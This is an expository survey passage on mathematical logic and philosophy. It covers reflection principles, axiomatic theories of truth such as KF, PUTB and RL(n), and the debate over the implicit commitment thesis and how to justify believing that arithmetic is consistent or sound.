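Another way to make up the lost strength is to add reflection. Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated reflection over full disquotational truth*, start from the theory TS₀, which lets us infer T(A) from A and A from T(A) for every sentence A, even when the premise is only an assumption. In classical logic, this would be inconsistent because of λ. In the logic of TS₀, we cannot always assert "not-A or B" when B follows from A. So λ and ¬λ follow from each other, but neither is a theorem.

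TS₀ has only weak arithmetic, with induction for formulas whose quantifiers are bounded, and its truth principles add no arithmetical theorems. For any particular A and B, it shows that if both are true then A ∧ B is true, but it can't show this for all sentences at once. Reflection fills the gap between "each" and "all":

- The first round gives the general principles for "and", "or" and "not", and full induction for formulas that contain T.
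- The second round gives the principles for quantifiers, and so all of PKF. It also gives transfinite induction up to ω^ω, which PKF does not prove.
- ω rounds give transfinite induction for every ordinal below ω^(ω²).
- Continuing through the ordinals below ε₀ gives as much induction as KF has.

Uniform and global reflection, stated as rules, are equivalent in this setting. Kripke's fixed points remain models at every stage, so the reasoner can keep asserting that what she has proved is true.

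*Hypatia's silence* takes the process further through a fictional mathematician, Hypatia, who starts with weak arithmetic, adopts the two truth rules, and keeps reflecting under the autonomy condition until she reaches Γ₀. This removes the conflict between KF and its own soundness. But Hypatia again needs the ordinals and well-foundedness proofs that Feferman introduced truth to avoid.

Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, object that Hypatia's new theorems come from reflection, not truth, because she could have obtained essentially the same arithmetic by reflecting on PA without a truth predicate. This is correct if she is given the notations up to Γ₀ in advance, but not if she has to prove that each ordering is well-founded before using it. Autonomous uniform reflection over PA stops at V(2, 0), but the truth predicate takes her further, since Halbach notes that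 the autonomous progression based on truth reaches Γ₀.

### Classical theories compatible with their own soundness

Researchers have also recently looked for theories of truth that keep classical logic and avoid the conflict. One approach, supervaluation, counts a sentence as true if it holds under every acceptable way of extending the truths found so far. This makes λ ∨ ¬λ true even though neither λ nor ¬λ is. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) adapts this approach for constructive mathematicians, who do not accept "A or not-A" in general. Andrea Cantini's classical version from 1990 proves the same arithmetical sentences as ID₁, a theory of inductive definitions far stronger than ramified analysis below Γ₀.

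In Cantini's theory, all theorems of logic are true, but the theory's own theorems cannot all be true. The theory contains the scheme T(A) → A. Let λ be the liar sentence, which is equivalent to ¬T(λ). If λ were true, λ would hold by the scheme, so λ would not be true. The theory therefore proves ¬T(λ), and hence λ. Global reflection for the theory, which states that all its theorems are true, would then give T(λ), a contradiction.

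Brocci and Leigh require a theory of truth to be consistent with its own reflection principles. They begin with PUTB, which adds to PA the principle that φ(n) is true if and only if φ(n), for every positive formula φ. In a positive formula, T occurs only within an even number of negations, so λ is not positive. PUTB has none of KF's compositional axioms, but it proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as KF.

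The argument against KF fails for PUTB because λ ∨ ¬λ isn't positive. We can add the claim that this disjunction is true, but the axioms don't let us infer that at least one of λ and ¬λ is true. The compatibility is therefore a somewhat weak result, since calling a non-positive theorem true has few consequences. For arithmetical theorems, which are all positive, the soundness claim keeps its full strength.

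Brocci and Leigh then strengthen PUTB without adding reflection principles. In their theory, CPUTB, a branch of a proof may loop back to an earlier line instead of ending at an axiom, provided the loop corresponds to a legitimate induction. These cyclic proofs capture features of the smallest fixed point that PUTB misses, and CPUTB proves the same arithmetical sentences as ID₁. A predicativist would probably reject this use of cycles, because defining a set as the smallest one that satisfies a condition refers to all the sets that satisfy it. How much someone can prove by reasoning about truth thus depends heavily on which principles of truth she starts with. This fits Halbach's view that results about reflective closure measure the power of a particular resource rather than reveal what was already implicit in the original theory.

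## The implicit commitment thesis and where it may fail

Feferman designed the reflective closure to determine what someone ought to accept if she has accepted a given theory. The question presupposes that accepting a theory obliges her to accept something more. Kreisel and Feferman relied on this idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when they used iterated reflection to find the limits of finitism and predicativity. Nicolai and Piazza note in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2018) that Feferman did not analyse the idea in its own right. In 2015 Walter Dean named it the implicit commitment thesis and gave it a standard wording, on which anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory S is also committed to further statements that are "expressible in the language of S" but "formally independent of its axioms". Consistency statements and reflection principles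 are the usual examples.

This wording leaves a good deal open, and much of the disagreement about the thesis comes from how people fill it in.

### Which theories, and what counts as accepting one

The thesis is false if it covers every theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence of its language, so there are no independent sentences for anyone to be committed to.

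Some consistent theories with enough arithmetic pose a different problem for the thesis. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that one can be warranted in believing, without justification, that a theory one already accepts is consistent. In stating the thesis, he describes the reflection principles of a strong, consistent theory as logically independent of it. Halbach objects that they are not always independent. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that PA is inconsistent. Since any contradiction provable in PA is also provable in this larger theory, the larger theory proves its own inconsistency, and adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, calls this theory "self-undermining".

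Halbach's other example conflicts only with a stronger principle, uniform reflection. It adds to PA a new predicate letter P with the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2), … and "for some x, not P(x)". The theory is consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those are all true if P(x) means "x is not m" for some number m that doesn't appear in them. The theory is even compatible with its own consistency statement. But uniform reflection yields "for every x, P(x)", which contradicts the last axiom.

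Both theories are ω-inconsistent, which means that each proves, for some formula φ, all of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … and also "for some x, not φ(x)". For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves of each number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, but also proves that some number does. Dean excludes such cases by restricting the thesis to ω-consistent theories that have listable axioms and contain elementary arithmetic, a weak theory of addition, multiplication and exponentiation.

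Halbach rejects restricting the thesis to ω-consistent theories, because a person should be able to tell whether the thesis applies to her theory. Every ω-consistent theory is consistent, so if she had to establish ω-consistency first, she could learn nothing new about consistency from the thesis. He also applies the thesis to PA + ¬Con(PA), so anyone who accepts that theory is committed to a contradiction. This seems right, since she has accepted a false claim about PA.

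For Halbach, accepting a theory means using it, not merely mentioning it. Algebraists state the axioms of group theory without accepting them in this sense, because the axioms describe many different structures and nobody takes them to be true without qualification. Someone could also study PA + ¬Con(PA) as a correct description of a non-standard model, where some "proofs" are infinite objects, without committing to the theory's consistency.

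On this thesis, a person must also accept a theory under a particular description of its axioms. Otherwise, everyone who accepts PA would be committed to Fermat's last theorem, because the rigged theory PA′ has the same axioms as PA, but Con(PA′) implies the theorem.

### Which statements, and how often

Defenders of the thesis disagree about which soundness statement follows. *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), by Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, derives uniform reflection from a few general assumptions about commitment. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues only for local reflection. The difference matters if reflection is iterated, because no progression of local reflection over PA proves Goodstein's theorem, while a single step of uniform reflection does.

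Dean's wording doesn't guarantee that the step from S to S + RFN(S) repeats. It concerns theories that someone accepts, and a person may be committed to S + RFN(S) without accepting it, perhaps because she has never thought about it. To get a second step, we must also assume that being committed to a theory has the same consequences as accepting it. Halbach makes repetition through the infinite ordinals part of the thesis. Głowacki and Łełyk, in *Reflecting on believability*, ask which sentences someone *should* accept upon accepting a theory. On that reading, the second step applies only once she has accepted the sentences she should.

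Others don't require the additional statements to be in the language of S. Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti, whose 2026 article on epistemic stability Halbach quotes, speak only of "additional statements, such as S's consistency". Some replies to Dean depend on dropping this requirement.

### Positions that seem to stop

Dean doubts the thesis even for theories that meet his conditions. He calls a theory epistemically stable if someone can have a coherent rationale for accepting it without being obliged to accept statements that its axioms don't imply.

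One of his examples is Tait's finitist, who accepts primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). If the finitist were committed to RFN(PRA), then by the theorem of Kreisel and Lévy he would be committed to all of PA, which is more than he can justify on Tait's account.

Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's 1987 view of PA. Isaacson holds that PA is "complete with respect to purely arithmetical truth", meaning that its theorems are the truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers. Goodstein's theorem is also true, but on this view we need concepts beyond the numbers, such as infinite ordinals, to see that it is. Similarly, we recognize that Con(PA) is true only if we understand that it is about proofs in PA. A follower of Isaacson can accept Con(PA), but not merely because she accepts PA.

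Dean also points out that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction. Over PA, uniform reflection amounts to induction up to ε₀, and it may seem implausible that accepting ordinary induction commits someone to that. Brauer doesn't find it very implausible and sees little point in arguing about such intuitions.

Nicolai and Piazza add the more extreme case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that exponentiation always produces a number. The usual calculation of 2ⁿ takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the argument that it ends seems circular. Nicolai and Piazza take a weak theory that Nelson could accept and show that adding uniform reflection for pure logic, without any mathematical axioms, gives PA. The argument is much the same as the one from PRA to PA, because the separate proofs for each number in that argument use only logic. A follower of Nelson therefore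 could not be committed even to the soundness of logic in this form.

According to Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, Dean's definition comes very close to contradicting the thesis. If a coherent rationale lets someone accept S without further commitments, the thesis is false for S. The definition therefore settles little by itself, and the dispute depends on whether Tait's finitist and Isaacson's follower really accept a theory and have good reason to take on no further commitments.

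### A semantic core

Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples but keep a version of the thesis by allowing commitments outside the language of S. On their view, anyone who accepts S is committed to a "semantic core", which consists of the compositional axioms for truth in the language of S and the statement that all non-logical axioms of S are true. Any further commitments depend on her reasons for accepting S.

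The core does not prove that S is sound, because it lacks the induction for truth that CT(PA) uses to extend truth from the axioms to all theorems. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that if S contains elementary arithmetic, adding the core proves no new sentences in the language of S. Tait's finitist could therefore add the core to PRA without proving any new theorems of arithmetic. The same result is still only a conjecture for the weaker theory that Nelson could accept.

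Someone who follows Isaacson may have no commitments beyond the core. Feferman's reasoner also applies induction to the truth predicate, and so reaches the Kripke–Feferman theory, KF. Nicolai and Piazza point out that if we exclude the truth predicate from induction, KF adds no arithmetical theorems either. So the two reasoners may agree about truth and differ only about whether induction applies to new vocabulary.

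This diagnosis is helpful, but the thesis it rescues is much weaker than the original. Kreisel and Feferman were interested in commitments because they lead to stronger theories, but the core yields no new arithmetical theorems. Adding a second core on top of the first would not change this.

Colclough questions whether the core is the same for everyone. Nothing in Isaacson's view, he argues, favours compositional truth over induction for truth, and he proves that an alternative package is just as harmless:

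| Added to PA | Induction for formulas containing "true" | New arithmetical theorems |
|---|---|---|
| compositional axioms, and "all axioms of PA are true" | no | none |
| "φ(n) is true if and only if φ(n)" for each arithmetical formula φ, and "all axioms of PA are true" | yes | none |
| compositional axioms | yes, even if only for formulas with bounded quantifiers | Con(PA) and others |

A follower of Isaacson can adopt either of the first two packages, but if she adopts both, she can prove Con(PA). Her acceptance of PA gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, which counts strongly against a fixed core.

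Colclough still thinks that weakened versions of the thesis and of stability are compatible. The weakened thesis allows the additional statements to be in any language, and weakened stability rules out only new sentences in the language of S. Both packages meet these conditions. But if Isaacson's follower were asked whether she accepts the compositional axioms because she accepts PA, he expects she would say no, though she needn't find them unacceptable. He also concedes that even the weakened thesis goes beyond the strict tenets of her position. Taken strictly, then, her position remains a counterexample.

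### Brauer's argument from certainty

Brauer defends the thesis in its original sense, where the new commitments are sentences in the language of S, but only for theories that are mathematically certain. Someone is mathematically certain of a sentence if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it, even if she has philosophical worries about whether numbers exist. A test that makes it very likely that a number is prime doesn't provide this certainty, because it leaves mathematical grounds for doubt. Brauer claims that anyone who is certain of the axioms of S, under a description she grasps, is also in a position to be certain of every instance of local reflection for S.

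Brauer argues from the idea that any ground for doubting a theorem is also a ground for doubting the axioms from which it follows. Suppose someone who is certain of the axioms of S had mathematical grounds for doubting "if S proves φ, then φ". There would then be a mathematically plausible scenario in which S proves φ but φ fails. Some axiom of S would also have to fail in that scenario, but she is certain of the axioms, so there is no such scenario. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few basic axioms and no induction but is strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. He asks sceptics what mathematical grounds they have for doubting those axioms.

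The argument doesn't require a theory of truth, and the person need not be able to state it herself, but it assumes that whatever is provable from axioms that hold also holds. The strength of this assumption is easiest to see in Robinson arithmetic, because we can join its finitely many axioms into one sentence A. "Robinson arithmetic proves φ" then amounts to "logic proves A → φ", and the assumption becomes "if logic proves A → φ, then A → φ", an instance of local reflection for pure logic. So Brauer bases trust in a theory on trust in logic. Most people will grant him that, but Halbach insists that soundness proofs are not trivial and that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating logical calculi.

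The argument also doesn't extend to ordinary justified belief. As Brauer explains, a parallel argument would assume that someone justified in believing the axioms of S is in a position to be justified in believing whatever S proves. Since nobody is justified in believing 0 = 1, it would then follow that nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That notion of justification is very demanding, because Frege arguably had good reasons for the axioms in which Russell found a contradiction.

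Where the argument does apply, it can be repeated. If S is certain, so is S + Rfn(S), and so on. Brauer concludes that nobody can be certain that a listable set of axioms implies exactly the mathematically certain sentences. Someone who was certain of this could also be certain that the axioms are consistent. But by Gödel's theorem, the axioms do not imply their own consistency, so they would miss a mathematically certain sentence.

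Brauer's replies to Dean depend only on the requirement that the person grasp a description of the theory, not on certainty. His reply about finitism is convincing. Tait's finitist cannot state the general principle behind PRA's definitions, so he has no description of PRA under which he accepts it as a whole, and the thesis doesn't apply to him.

Brauer partly concedes Isaacson's objection. A very intelligent animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason from them without having a general concept of proof, and so be unable to accept a reflection principle. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept, which humans have or can acquire. Isaacson's view can still be correct, because it concerns what we can know from a grasp of the numbers alone, but it is then a poor objection to a thesis about people, who can ask whether everything they could prove from PA is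 true.

### Accepting a theory as an instrument

So far, accepting a theory has meant believing its axioms. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, consider someone who accepts a theory only as an instrument. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, she still has non-trivial commitments, but they are weaker than those of someone who accepts the theory as a foundation.

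One case study is Reinhardt's proposal to accept only the sentences that KF proves to be true. KF conflicts with the claim that all its theorems are true, but this is less of a problem for a follower of Reinhardt, who never made that claim. She relies only on the inference from "KF proves that A is true" to A.

Hilbert's programme provides a simpler example. Someone might use a strong theory S of infinite sets only to prove Π₁ sentences of arithmetic. She needs those theorems to be true, and Con(S) guarantees that they are, so she does not need the stronger reflection principles.

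Even the commitment to consistency may be weaker than it seems. Brauer discusses the argument that using S makes sense only if S is consistent, since everything follows from a contradiction. He replies that the shortest proof of a contradiction might be too long for anyone to carry out, so S could still be perfectly reliable in practice. And even if using S does presuppose its consistency, that gives us only a practical reason to assume S is consistent, not evidence that it is.

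### Overthinking

In March 2026, Halbach raised what he calls the overthinking objection. If the thesis is correct and the step repeats, a person who accepts a reasonable theory may be committed to every sentence. Before accepting the theory, she would have to check that the whole progression starting from it is consistent, not just the theory itself.

Halbach's main example is a theory of truth, RL(0). PA + ¬Con(PA) is not a good example, since nobody would call it reasonable. RL(0) consists of PA, with induction for all formulas, and a truth predicate for all sentences, including those that contain it. Its only truth axioms are that ¬A is true if and only if A is not true, and the corresponding principles for "and" and "every". They don't specify which equations are true or when "A is true" is itself true. RL(0) proves that all theorems of logic without identity are true. It is ω-consistent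 and proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA.

RL(n + 1) adds to RL(n) the global reflection principle "everything RL(n) proves is true", and RL(ω) is the union of the theories RL(n). Every arithmetical theorem of RL(ω) is true. But RL(ω) is ω-inconsistent, and RL(ω + 1) is inconsistent. Both results come from a type of sentence that Vann McGee studied in 1985, which also causes the trouble with the Friedman–Sheard theory. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ equivalent to "for some n, γ_n is not true", where γ₀ is γ and γ_(n+1) is the sentence "γ_n is true".

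1. Suppose that γ fails. Then γ_n is true for every n. In particular, γ itself is true.
2. Since γ_(n+1) is also true for every n, each sentence "γ_n is true" is true. By the axiom for "every", the sentence "for every n, γ_n is true" is true.
3. This sentence is equivalent to ¬γ. So ¬γ is true, and by the axiom for "not", γ is not true, which contradicts line 1. An early stage of the progression can carry out this argument, so it proves γ.
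4. The next stage proves that γ is true, the one after it proves that "γ is true" is true, and so on. RL(ω) therefore proves "γ_n is true" for each n. But it also proves γ, and hence "for some n, γ_n is not true". So it is ω-inconsistent.
5. RL(ω + 1) proves that RL(ω) proves every γ_n. Global reflection then gives "for every n, γ_n is true", which contradicts γ.

Someone who worked through the finite stages would not come across a false arithmetical theorem at any of them.

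Adding reflection can also produce inconsistency when no truth predicate applies to itself. Halbach gives another example, a theory with infinitely many truth predicates, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, each of which applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. All the arithmetical theorems of this theory are true, but adding its uniform reflection scheme makes it inconsistent. Each predicate depends on the next, and there is no last one, so the hierarchy of truth predicates has no bottom level.

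Neither example threatens PA. If the axioms of a theory are true, every stage at a genuine ordinal notation is sound. RL(0) has models, but its truth predicate cannot mean truth in all of them, or in any that satisfies the whole progression. A defender of the thesis can therefore say that RL(0) is a mistaken theory of truth, and that it commits its adherents to a contradiction for much the same reason as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. Halbach anticipates this reply and asks what makes a theory unreasonable. If the only answer is that its progression eventually becomes inconsistent, nobody can tell in advance which theories are safe to accept. The reply saves the thesis as a claim about what follows from accepting a theory, but doesn't make it a useful guide to which theories to accept. Halbach says assessing the objection requires more examples, and he is still looking for a natural theory that becomes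 inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection.

He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks we accept PA, quickly add a structure that satisfies it or a theory of truth, piece together an informal soundness proof, and then forget the additional assumptions. With less familiar theories, it isn't clear which assumptions to add. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, also examines a range of arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. Brauer's argument partly supports the diagnosis of forgotten assumptions, since it relies on the soundness of logic, which the axioms of S do not provide. But people who accept PA nearly always trust logic and have some notion of truth. That would explain why it seems so odd to accept PA and doubt its consistency, even if the axioms alone don't commit anyone to believing that PA is consistent.

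## Ways to justify the step from a theory to its soundness

A person who accepts PA may have good reasons to believe it is sound, even if accepting PA doesn't by itself commit anyone to its soundness. Philosophers and logicians have proposed several such reasons, which differ in what they assume and in the strength of the reflection principle they support.

### Proof from truth axioms

The most direct justification would be a proof of soundness. CT(PA), which adds compositional truth axioms to PA and allows induction for formulas containing "true", proves global reflection for PA. Stewart Shapiro in 1998 and Jeffrey Ketland in 1999 used this result to argue against deflationism, the view that truth is only a device for expressing generalizations and has no content of its own.

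Ketland (2005), in *Deflationism and the Gödel phenomena*, restates the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a deflationary theory of truth. The theory should be conservative, meaning that adding it to a theory S yields no new theorems in the language of S, and adequate, meaning that it proves that all theorems of S are true. If S is consistent and contains PA, no theory of truth meets both conditions, because the truth of all theorems of S implies Con(S), which S does not prove. Ketland concludes that an adequate notion of truth has real content.

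Deflationists usually favour the axioms "'A' is true if and only if A", one for each sentence A in the language of S. These are conservative over S because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and S can define truth for any finite list of sentences. But Ketland (2000), in *Conservativeness and translation-dependent T-schemes*, proved that absurd variants are conservative too, such as one that swaps addition and multiplication on the right-hand side, so that "2 + 3 = 5" is true if and only if 2 × 3 = 5. Being conservative therefore does little to recommend a theory of truth. Conversely, Nicolai, in *Deflationary truth and the ontology of expressions*, agrees that truth axioms go beyond the base theory but denies that this gives truth a substantial role in explanations.

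The proof assumes more than it establishes. CT(PA) is much stronger than PA, so the proof won't reassure someone who is unsure whether PA is sound. Łełyk and Nicolai object in *A theory of implicit commitment* that the proof only moves the problem, because we now need to know why someone justified in believing S is also justified in believing a strong theory of truth for S.

### Adopting the scheme directly

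Neil Tennant replied to Shapiro and Ketland in 2002 that a deflationist doesn't have to state that all theorems of S are true. She can express her confidence in S by adopting local reflection, □φ → φ, which doesn't mention truth. In a later reply he wrote that "no further justification is needed", since the reflection axioms only express commitments she already had. In *Deflationism and the Gödel phenomena* (2005), he compares reflection principles to the new axioms that, in Gödel's words, "again and again become evident" as mathematics develops.

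Cieśliński, in *Truth, Conservativeness, and Provability*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. Someone who uses PA notices that she is ready to accept any sentence that has a proof in PA.
2. The axioms of local reflection express part of this in the language of arithmetic.
3. So she should accept these axioms.

Cieśliński finds this convincing if accepting PA means being ready to accept whatever it proves, although he takes line 2 for granted. His verdict seems too generous. Line 1 is about the person, and would be equally true of someone who used an inconsistent theory, but the axiom □φ → φ is not about her. To get from line 1 to the axiom, she needs an assumption such as "if I am ready to accept φ, then φ". Another post to the same mailing-list discussion, also called *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, lists this assumption among three that may be hidden in Tennant's step. The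 others are that she is consistent and that the sentences she will accept are closed under reflection. Each is a form of self-trust, which the step was supposed to justify.

Cieśliński's own objection is that Tennant's solution is useless to a deflationist. If truth is a device for generalizing, a theory of truth should prove the most basic generalizations, such as "all theorems of logic are true". Local reflection for PA doesn't help with this, since it does not contain the word "true". And no conservative theory with the compositional axioms can prove it, because Cieśliński showed that these axioms, together with the truth of logic, imply that all theorems of PA are true. His proof doesn't use induction for formulas containing "true":

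1. Suppose that PA proves ψ. The proof uses some induction axioms α₀, …, αₛ and some of PA's finitely many other axioms, whose conjunction is W. Logic then proves that W and α₀, …, αₛ together imply ψ. Since logic is true and W is true, it is enough to show that the conjunction of α₀, …, αₛ is true.
2. Suppose that it is not. Each αᵣ is the induction axiom for some formula βᵣ. Let γ(x) be the formula stating that, for one of these βᵣ, βᵣ(0) holds and βᵣ passes from each number to the next, but βᵣ(x) fails. Logic proves that if one of the induction axioms fails, then γ(x) holds for some x. So "for some x, γ(x)" is true.
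3. By the compositional axioms, γ(a) is true for some particular number a.
4. But logic refutes γ(a), by going from βᵣ(0) to βᵣ(a) in a steps for each r. So the negation of γ(a) is true, which is a contradiction.

Cieśliński therefore suggests that, instead of reflecting on PA, the deflationist adopt uniform reflection for pure logic, including formulas that contain "true". By the argument that leads from PRA to PA, this gives induction for all those formulas. Adding the compositional axioms then gives CT(PA), and so global reflection for PA. This route still relies on the same unexplained step from using a system to asserting its soundness, now applied to logic in a richer language.

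### Entitlement without proof

Horsten tries to explain that step for the weakest principle, consistency. He starts from the philosopher Crispin Wright's notion of a cognitive project, a question together with a procedure for answering it, such as "What time is it?" and looking at one's watch. A project has presuppositions, for example that the watch works. According to Wright, we are entitled to rely on a presupposition without justifying it if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would need presuppositions that are no more secure. Answering arithmetical questions by proofs in PA is also a cognitive project, and it presupposes that PA is consistent.

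Horsten imagines a mathematician who is justified in believing the axioms of PA and whose mathematical beliefs do not go beyond PA. She comes to believe Con(PA) in three stages:

1. She notices that she accepts each axiom of PA, and that she accepts an induction axiom whatever formula it contains. By induction on the length of proofs, she concludes that she is disposed to accept every theorem of PA.
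2. She realizes that if she ever derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to the project would collapse. She can now become more cautious about PA or continue to believe its axioms fully. It would be irrational to believe them fully and remain agnostic about their consistency. So if she keeps her full belief, she comes to believe that PA is consistent.
3. She works through Gödel's coding and convinces herself that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses this belief.

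The inductions in stages 1 and 3 use new vocabulary for dispositions and symbols, but they add no arithmetical theorems. The new content comes in at stage 2, where she believes, without an argument, that PA is consistent. Wright thought that we are entitled only to trust a presupposition. Horsten argues that she is also entitled to believe it, and that if she knows the axioms of PA, she can come to know Con(PA).

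Her entitlement depends on her justification for the axioms. Someone who believes a guru merely because he assumes the guru is holy could go through similar stages, but would not be entitled to believe the guru is reliable.

Horsten claims only that the mathematician may take the step, not that she must. He mentions mathematicians who aren't confident that no one will ever find a contradiction in ZFC, and who can reasonably accept it more cautiously. Tait's finitist can stop at stage 1, because the induction there is not a finitist proof. Horsten therefore agrees with Dean that accepting a theory doesn't oblige anyone to accept more. He also leaves open whether a similar process could lead to uniform or global reflection.

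Halbach calls the argument a "sleight of hand" and says he would not accept it in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof by induction. The complaint is fair if we want to find out whether a theory is consistent. Frege could have gone through all three stages with his own axioms without discovering the contradiction that Russell later found. But Horsten asks whether it can be reasonable to believe in consistency without a soundness proof. He does not offer his account as a substitute for one, and he allows that the mathematician could justify Con(PA) by reasoning about truth. His account explains why most mathematicians, who have never seen a soundness proof, are not careless in believing in consistency.

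### Believability

Cieśliński developed a different account in his 2017 book *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth*. He takes accepting a theory S to mean believing that, for every theorem of S, there is a normally good enough reason to believe it. He calls a sentence "believable" if there is such a reason, and writes B(φ) for "φ is believable". As Łełyk and Nicolai present the system, it adds three axioms and a rule to S:

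- If S proves φ, then B(φ). Here φ may contain B, but S makes no special assumptions about B.
- If B(φ → ψ) and B(φ), then B(ψ).
- If it is believable that φ(n) is believable for every number n, then "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.
- Necessitation: once the system has proved φ, infer B(φ).

We can derive uniform reflection from these by using small reflection, the fact that S proves each particular case of "if y codes a proof of φ(ẋ), then φ(ẋ)":

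1. S proves that each of these cases, for all numbers x and y, has a proof in S.
2. By the first axiom, each case is believable.
3. The system has now proved "for all x and y, the case for x and y is believable". By necessitation, this sentence is itself believable.
4. By the third axiom, the general statement "for all x and y, if y codes a proof of φ(ẋ), then φ(x)" is believable.
5. The general statement is equivalent to the axiom of RFN(S) for φ. By the first two axioms, that axiom is believable too.

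The same kind of reasoning then applies to S + RFN(S), and Cieśliński showed that the believable sentences include ω rounds of uniform reflection. Someone who finds a sentence believable can then believe it, unless she has an overriding reason not to. The commitment is therefore conditional, and if both φ and its negation are believable, she isn't committed to either.

Łełyk and Nicolai object mainly to line 3. Someone who accepts S can regard a proof in S as a good reason to believe its conclusion. But line 3 applies necessitation to a conclusion that depends on the axioms for B, and accepting S doesn't explain why she should trust those axioms. They also show that the rule is hard to weaken. If S proves no false Σ₁ sentences, and necessitation applies only once and only to theorems of S, then S already proves every believable arithmetical sentence. The objection is a good one, because at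 line 3 she treats her own reasoning about believability as a good enough reason for belief, so the assumptions already include some self-trust.

Głowacki and Łełyk studied the strength of the theory of believability and some of its extensions in 2024. They argue that their results favour the theory over its main competitors, which include theories of truth. Cieśliński had hoped to show that truth is "epistemically light", meaning that someone who accepts only the deflationist's axioms for truth could use believability to reach reflection principles, and from these the compositional axioms. But Głowacki and Łełyk conclude that a generalized version of the conservativeness argument applies to this proposal as well, so it doesn't support the claim that truth is light.

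### Axioms for commitment itself

Łełyk and Nicolai avoid both truth and believability by giving axioms for commitment. They write I(S) for a set of sentences to which anyone who is justified in believing S is implicitly committed. Both of their principles refer to what elementary arithmetic (EA) can prove, because they regard its resources as uncontroversial:

- Invariance: if EA proves that a certain simple procedure converts every proof in S′ into a proof in S of the same sentence, then I(S) includes I(S′).
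- Axiomatic reflection: if EA proves that φ(n) is an axiom of S for every number n, then I(S) includes "for every x, φ(x)".

They also assume that I(S) contains everything that follows logically from its members. Axiomatic reflection resembles uniform reflection but applies only to axioms, not to all theorems. A simple calculation decides whether a sentence is an axiom.

For any theory S that contains EA, uniform reflection follows in a few steps:

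1. Choose a formula φ(x). For numbers x and y, let θ(x, y) be the sentence "if y codes a proof in S of φ(ẋ), then φ(ẋ)".
2. EA proves that S proves θ(x, y) for all x and y, by small reflection.
3. Let S′ be the theory whose axioms are those of EA and all the sentences θ(x, y). By line 2, there is a simple procedure that converts proofs in S′ into proofs in S, and EA can verify that it works. By invariance, I(S) includes I(S′).
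4. By the definition of S′, EA proves that θ(x, y) is an axiom of S′ for all x and y. By axiomatic reflection, I(S′) includes the general statement "for all x and y, θ(x, y)".
5. This statement implies the axiom of RFN(S) for φ, so I(S) includes that axiom.

Neither principle has this effect alone. Invariance holds if I(S) is just S, and axiomatic reflection by itself adds no theorems to PA in its usual form. Łełyk and Nicolai also argue that both principles preserve justification. If they are right, someone justified in believing S can be justified in believing its uniform reflection scheme, not merely entitled to it. Wright's second condition for entitlement would then fail, because she could justify the presupposition from more basic principles.

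A sceptic could reject axiomatic reflection, and anyone who accepted P(0), P(1), P(2), … and "for some x, not P(x)" as axioms would have to, since adding it makes this theory inconsistent. But someone who accepts a theory under a description on which every φ(n) is an axiom will find it hard to deny that φ holds of every number.

Invariance is the better target for an objection. Someone who accepts PA can accept any particular θ(x, y) once she has its proof. Invariance requires more, because it commits her to S′ as a whole on the grounds that each axiom of S′ has a proof in PA. To accept all the axioms for that reason, she must already trust whatever PA proves, which is the kind of trust the argument was meant to justify. Łełyk and Nicolai think it uncontroversial that justified belief in S extends to S′, because S itself can prove that the conversion of proofs works. But S proves only that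 the proofs exist, which is less than proving their conclusions, as with PA and Goodstein's theorem.

Their own examples show how much a person's commitments depend on the way a theory is described. Let PA* have the axioms of PA and, for each number n, the axiom "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Z₂", where Z₂ is a much stronger theory of numbers and sets. If Z₂ is consistent, PA proves each of these added axioms by a calculation, so PA* has the same theorems as PA. Yet by axiomatic reflection, anyone who accepts PA* is committed to the consistency of Z₂. Someone who accepts PA avoids this commitment only because EA cannot prove that PA* reduces to PA.

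Łełyk and Nicolai also apply invariance to the semantic core, the truth axioms that Nicolai had earlier defended with Piazza. The core adds no arithmetical theorems to PA in its usual form. But PA has the same theorems as EA + RFN(EA), and EA can prove this. When we add the core to EA + RFN(EA) instead, we get the claim that every axiom "if EA proves φ, then φ" is true. This implies that all theorems of EA are true, and hence that all theorems of logic are true. By Cieśliński's theorem, all theorems of PA are then true. Łełyk and Nicolai count this against the idea that someone could stop at PA. One could equally count it against invariance, since the strength of the core depends on how PA is axiomatized.

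*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* extends the framework to theories in other languages. The difficulty is saying when two such theories should have the same commitments. Łełyk and Nicolai require translations between the theories to keep the numbers the same and to satisfy a strict condition of equivalence. It would not be enough to require that a translation of S′ into S turn theorems of S′ into theorems of S. By a result of Feferman, PA + ¬Con(PA) can be translated into PA in this way, by changing what counts as a number. If commitments carried over under such translations, PA would have inconsistent commitments, because those of PA + ¬Con(PA) are inconsistent. With their stricter version of invariance, Łełyk and Nicolai again derive uniform reflection, restricted to claims about all numbers.

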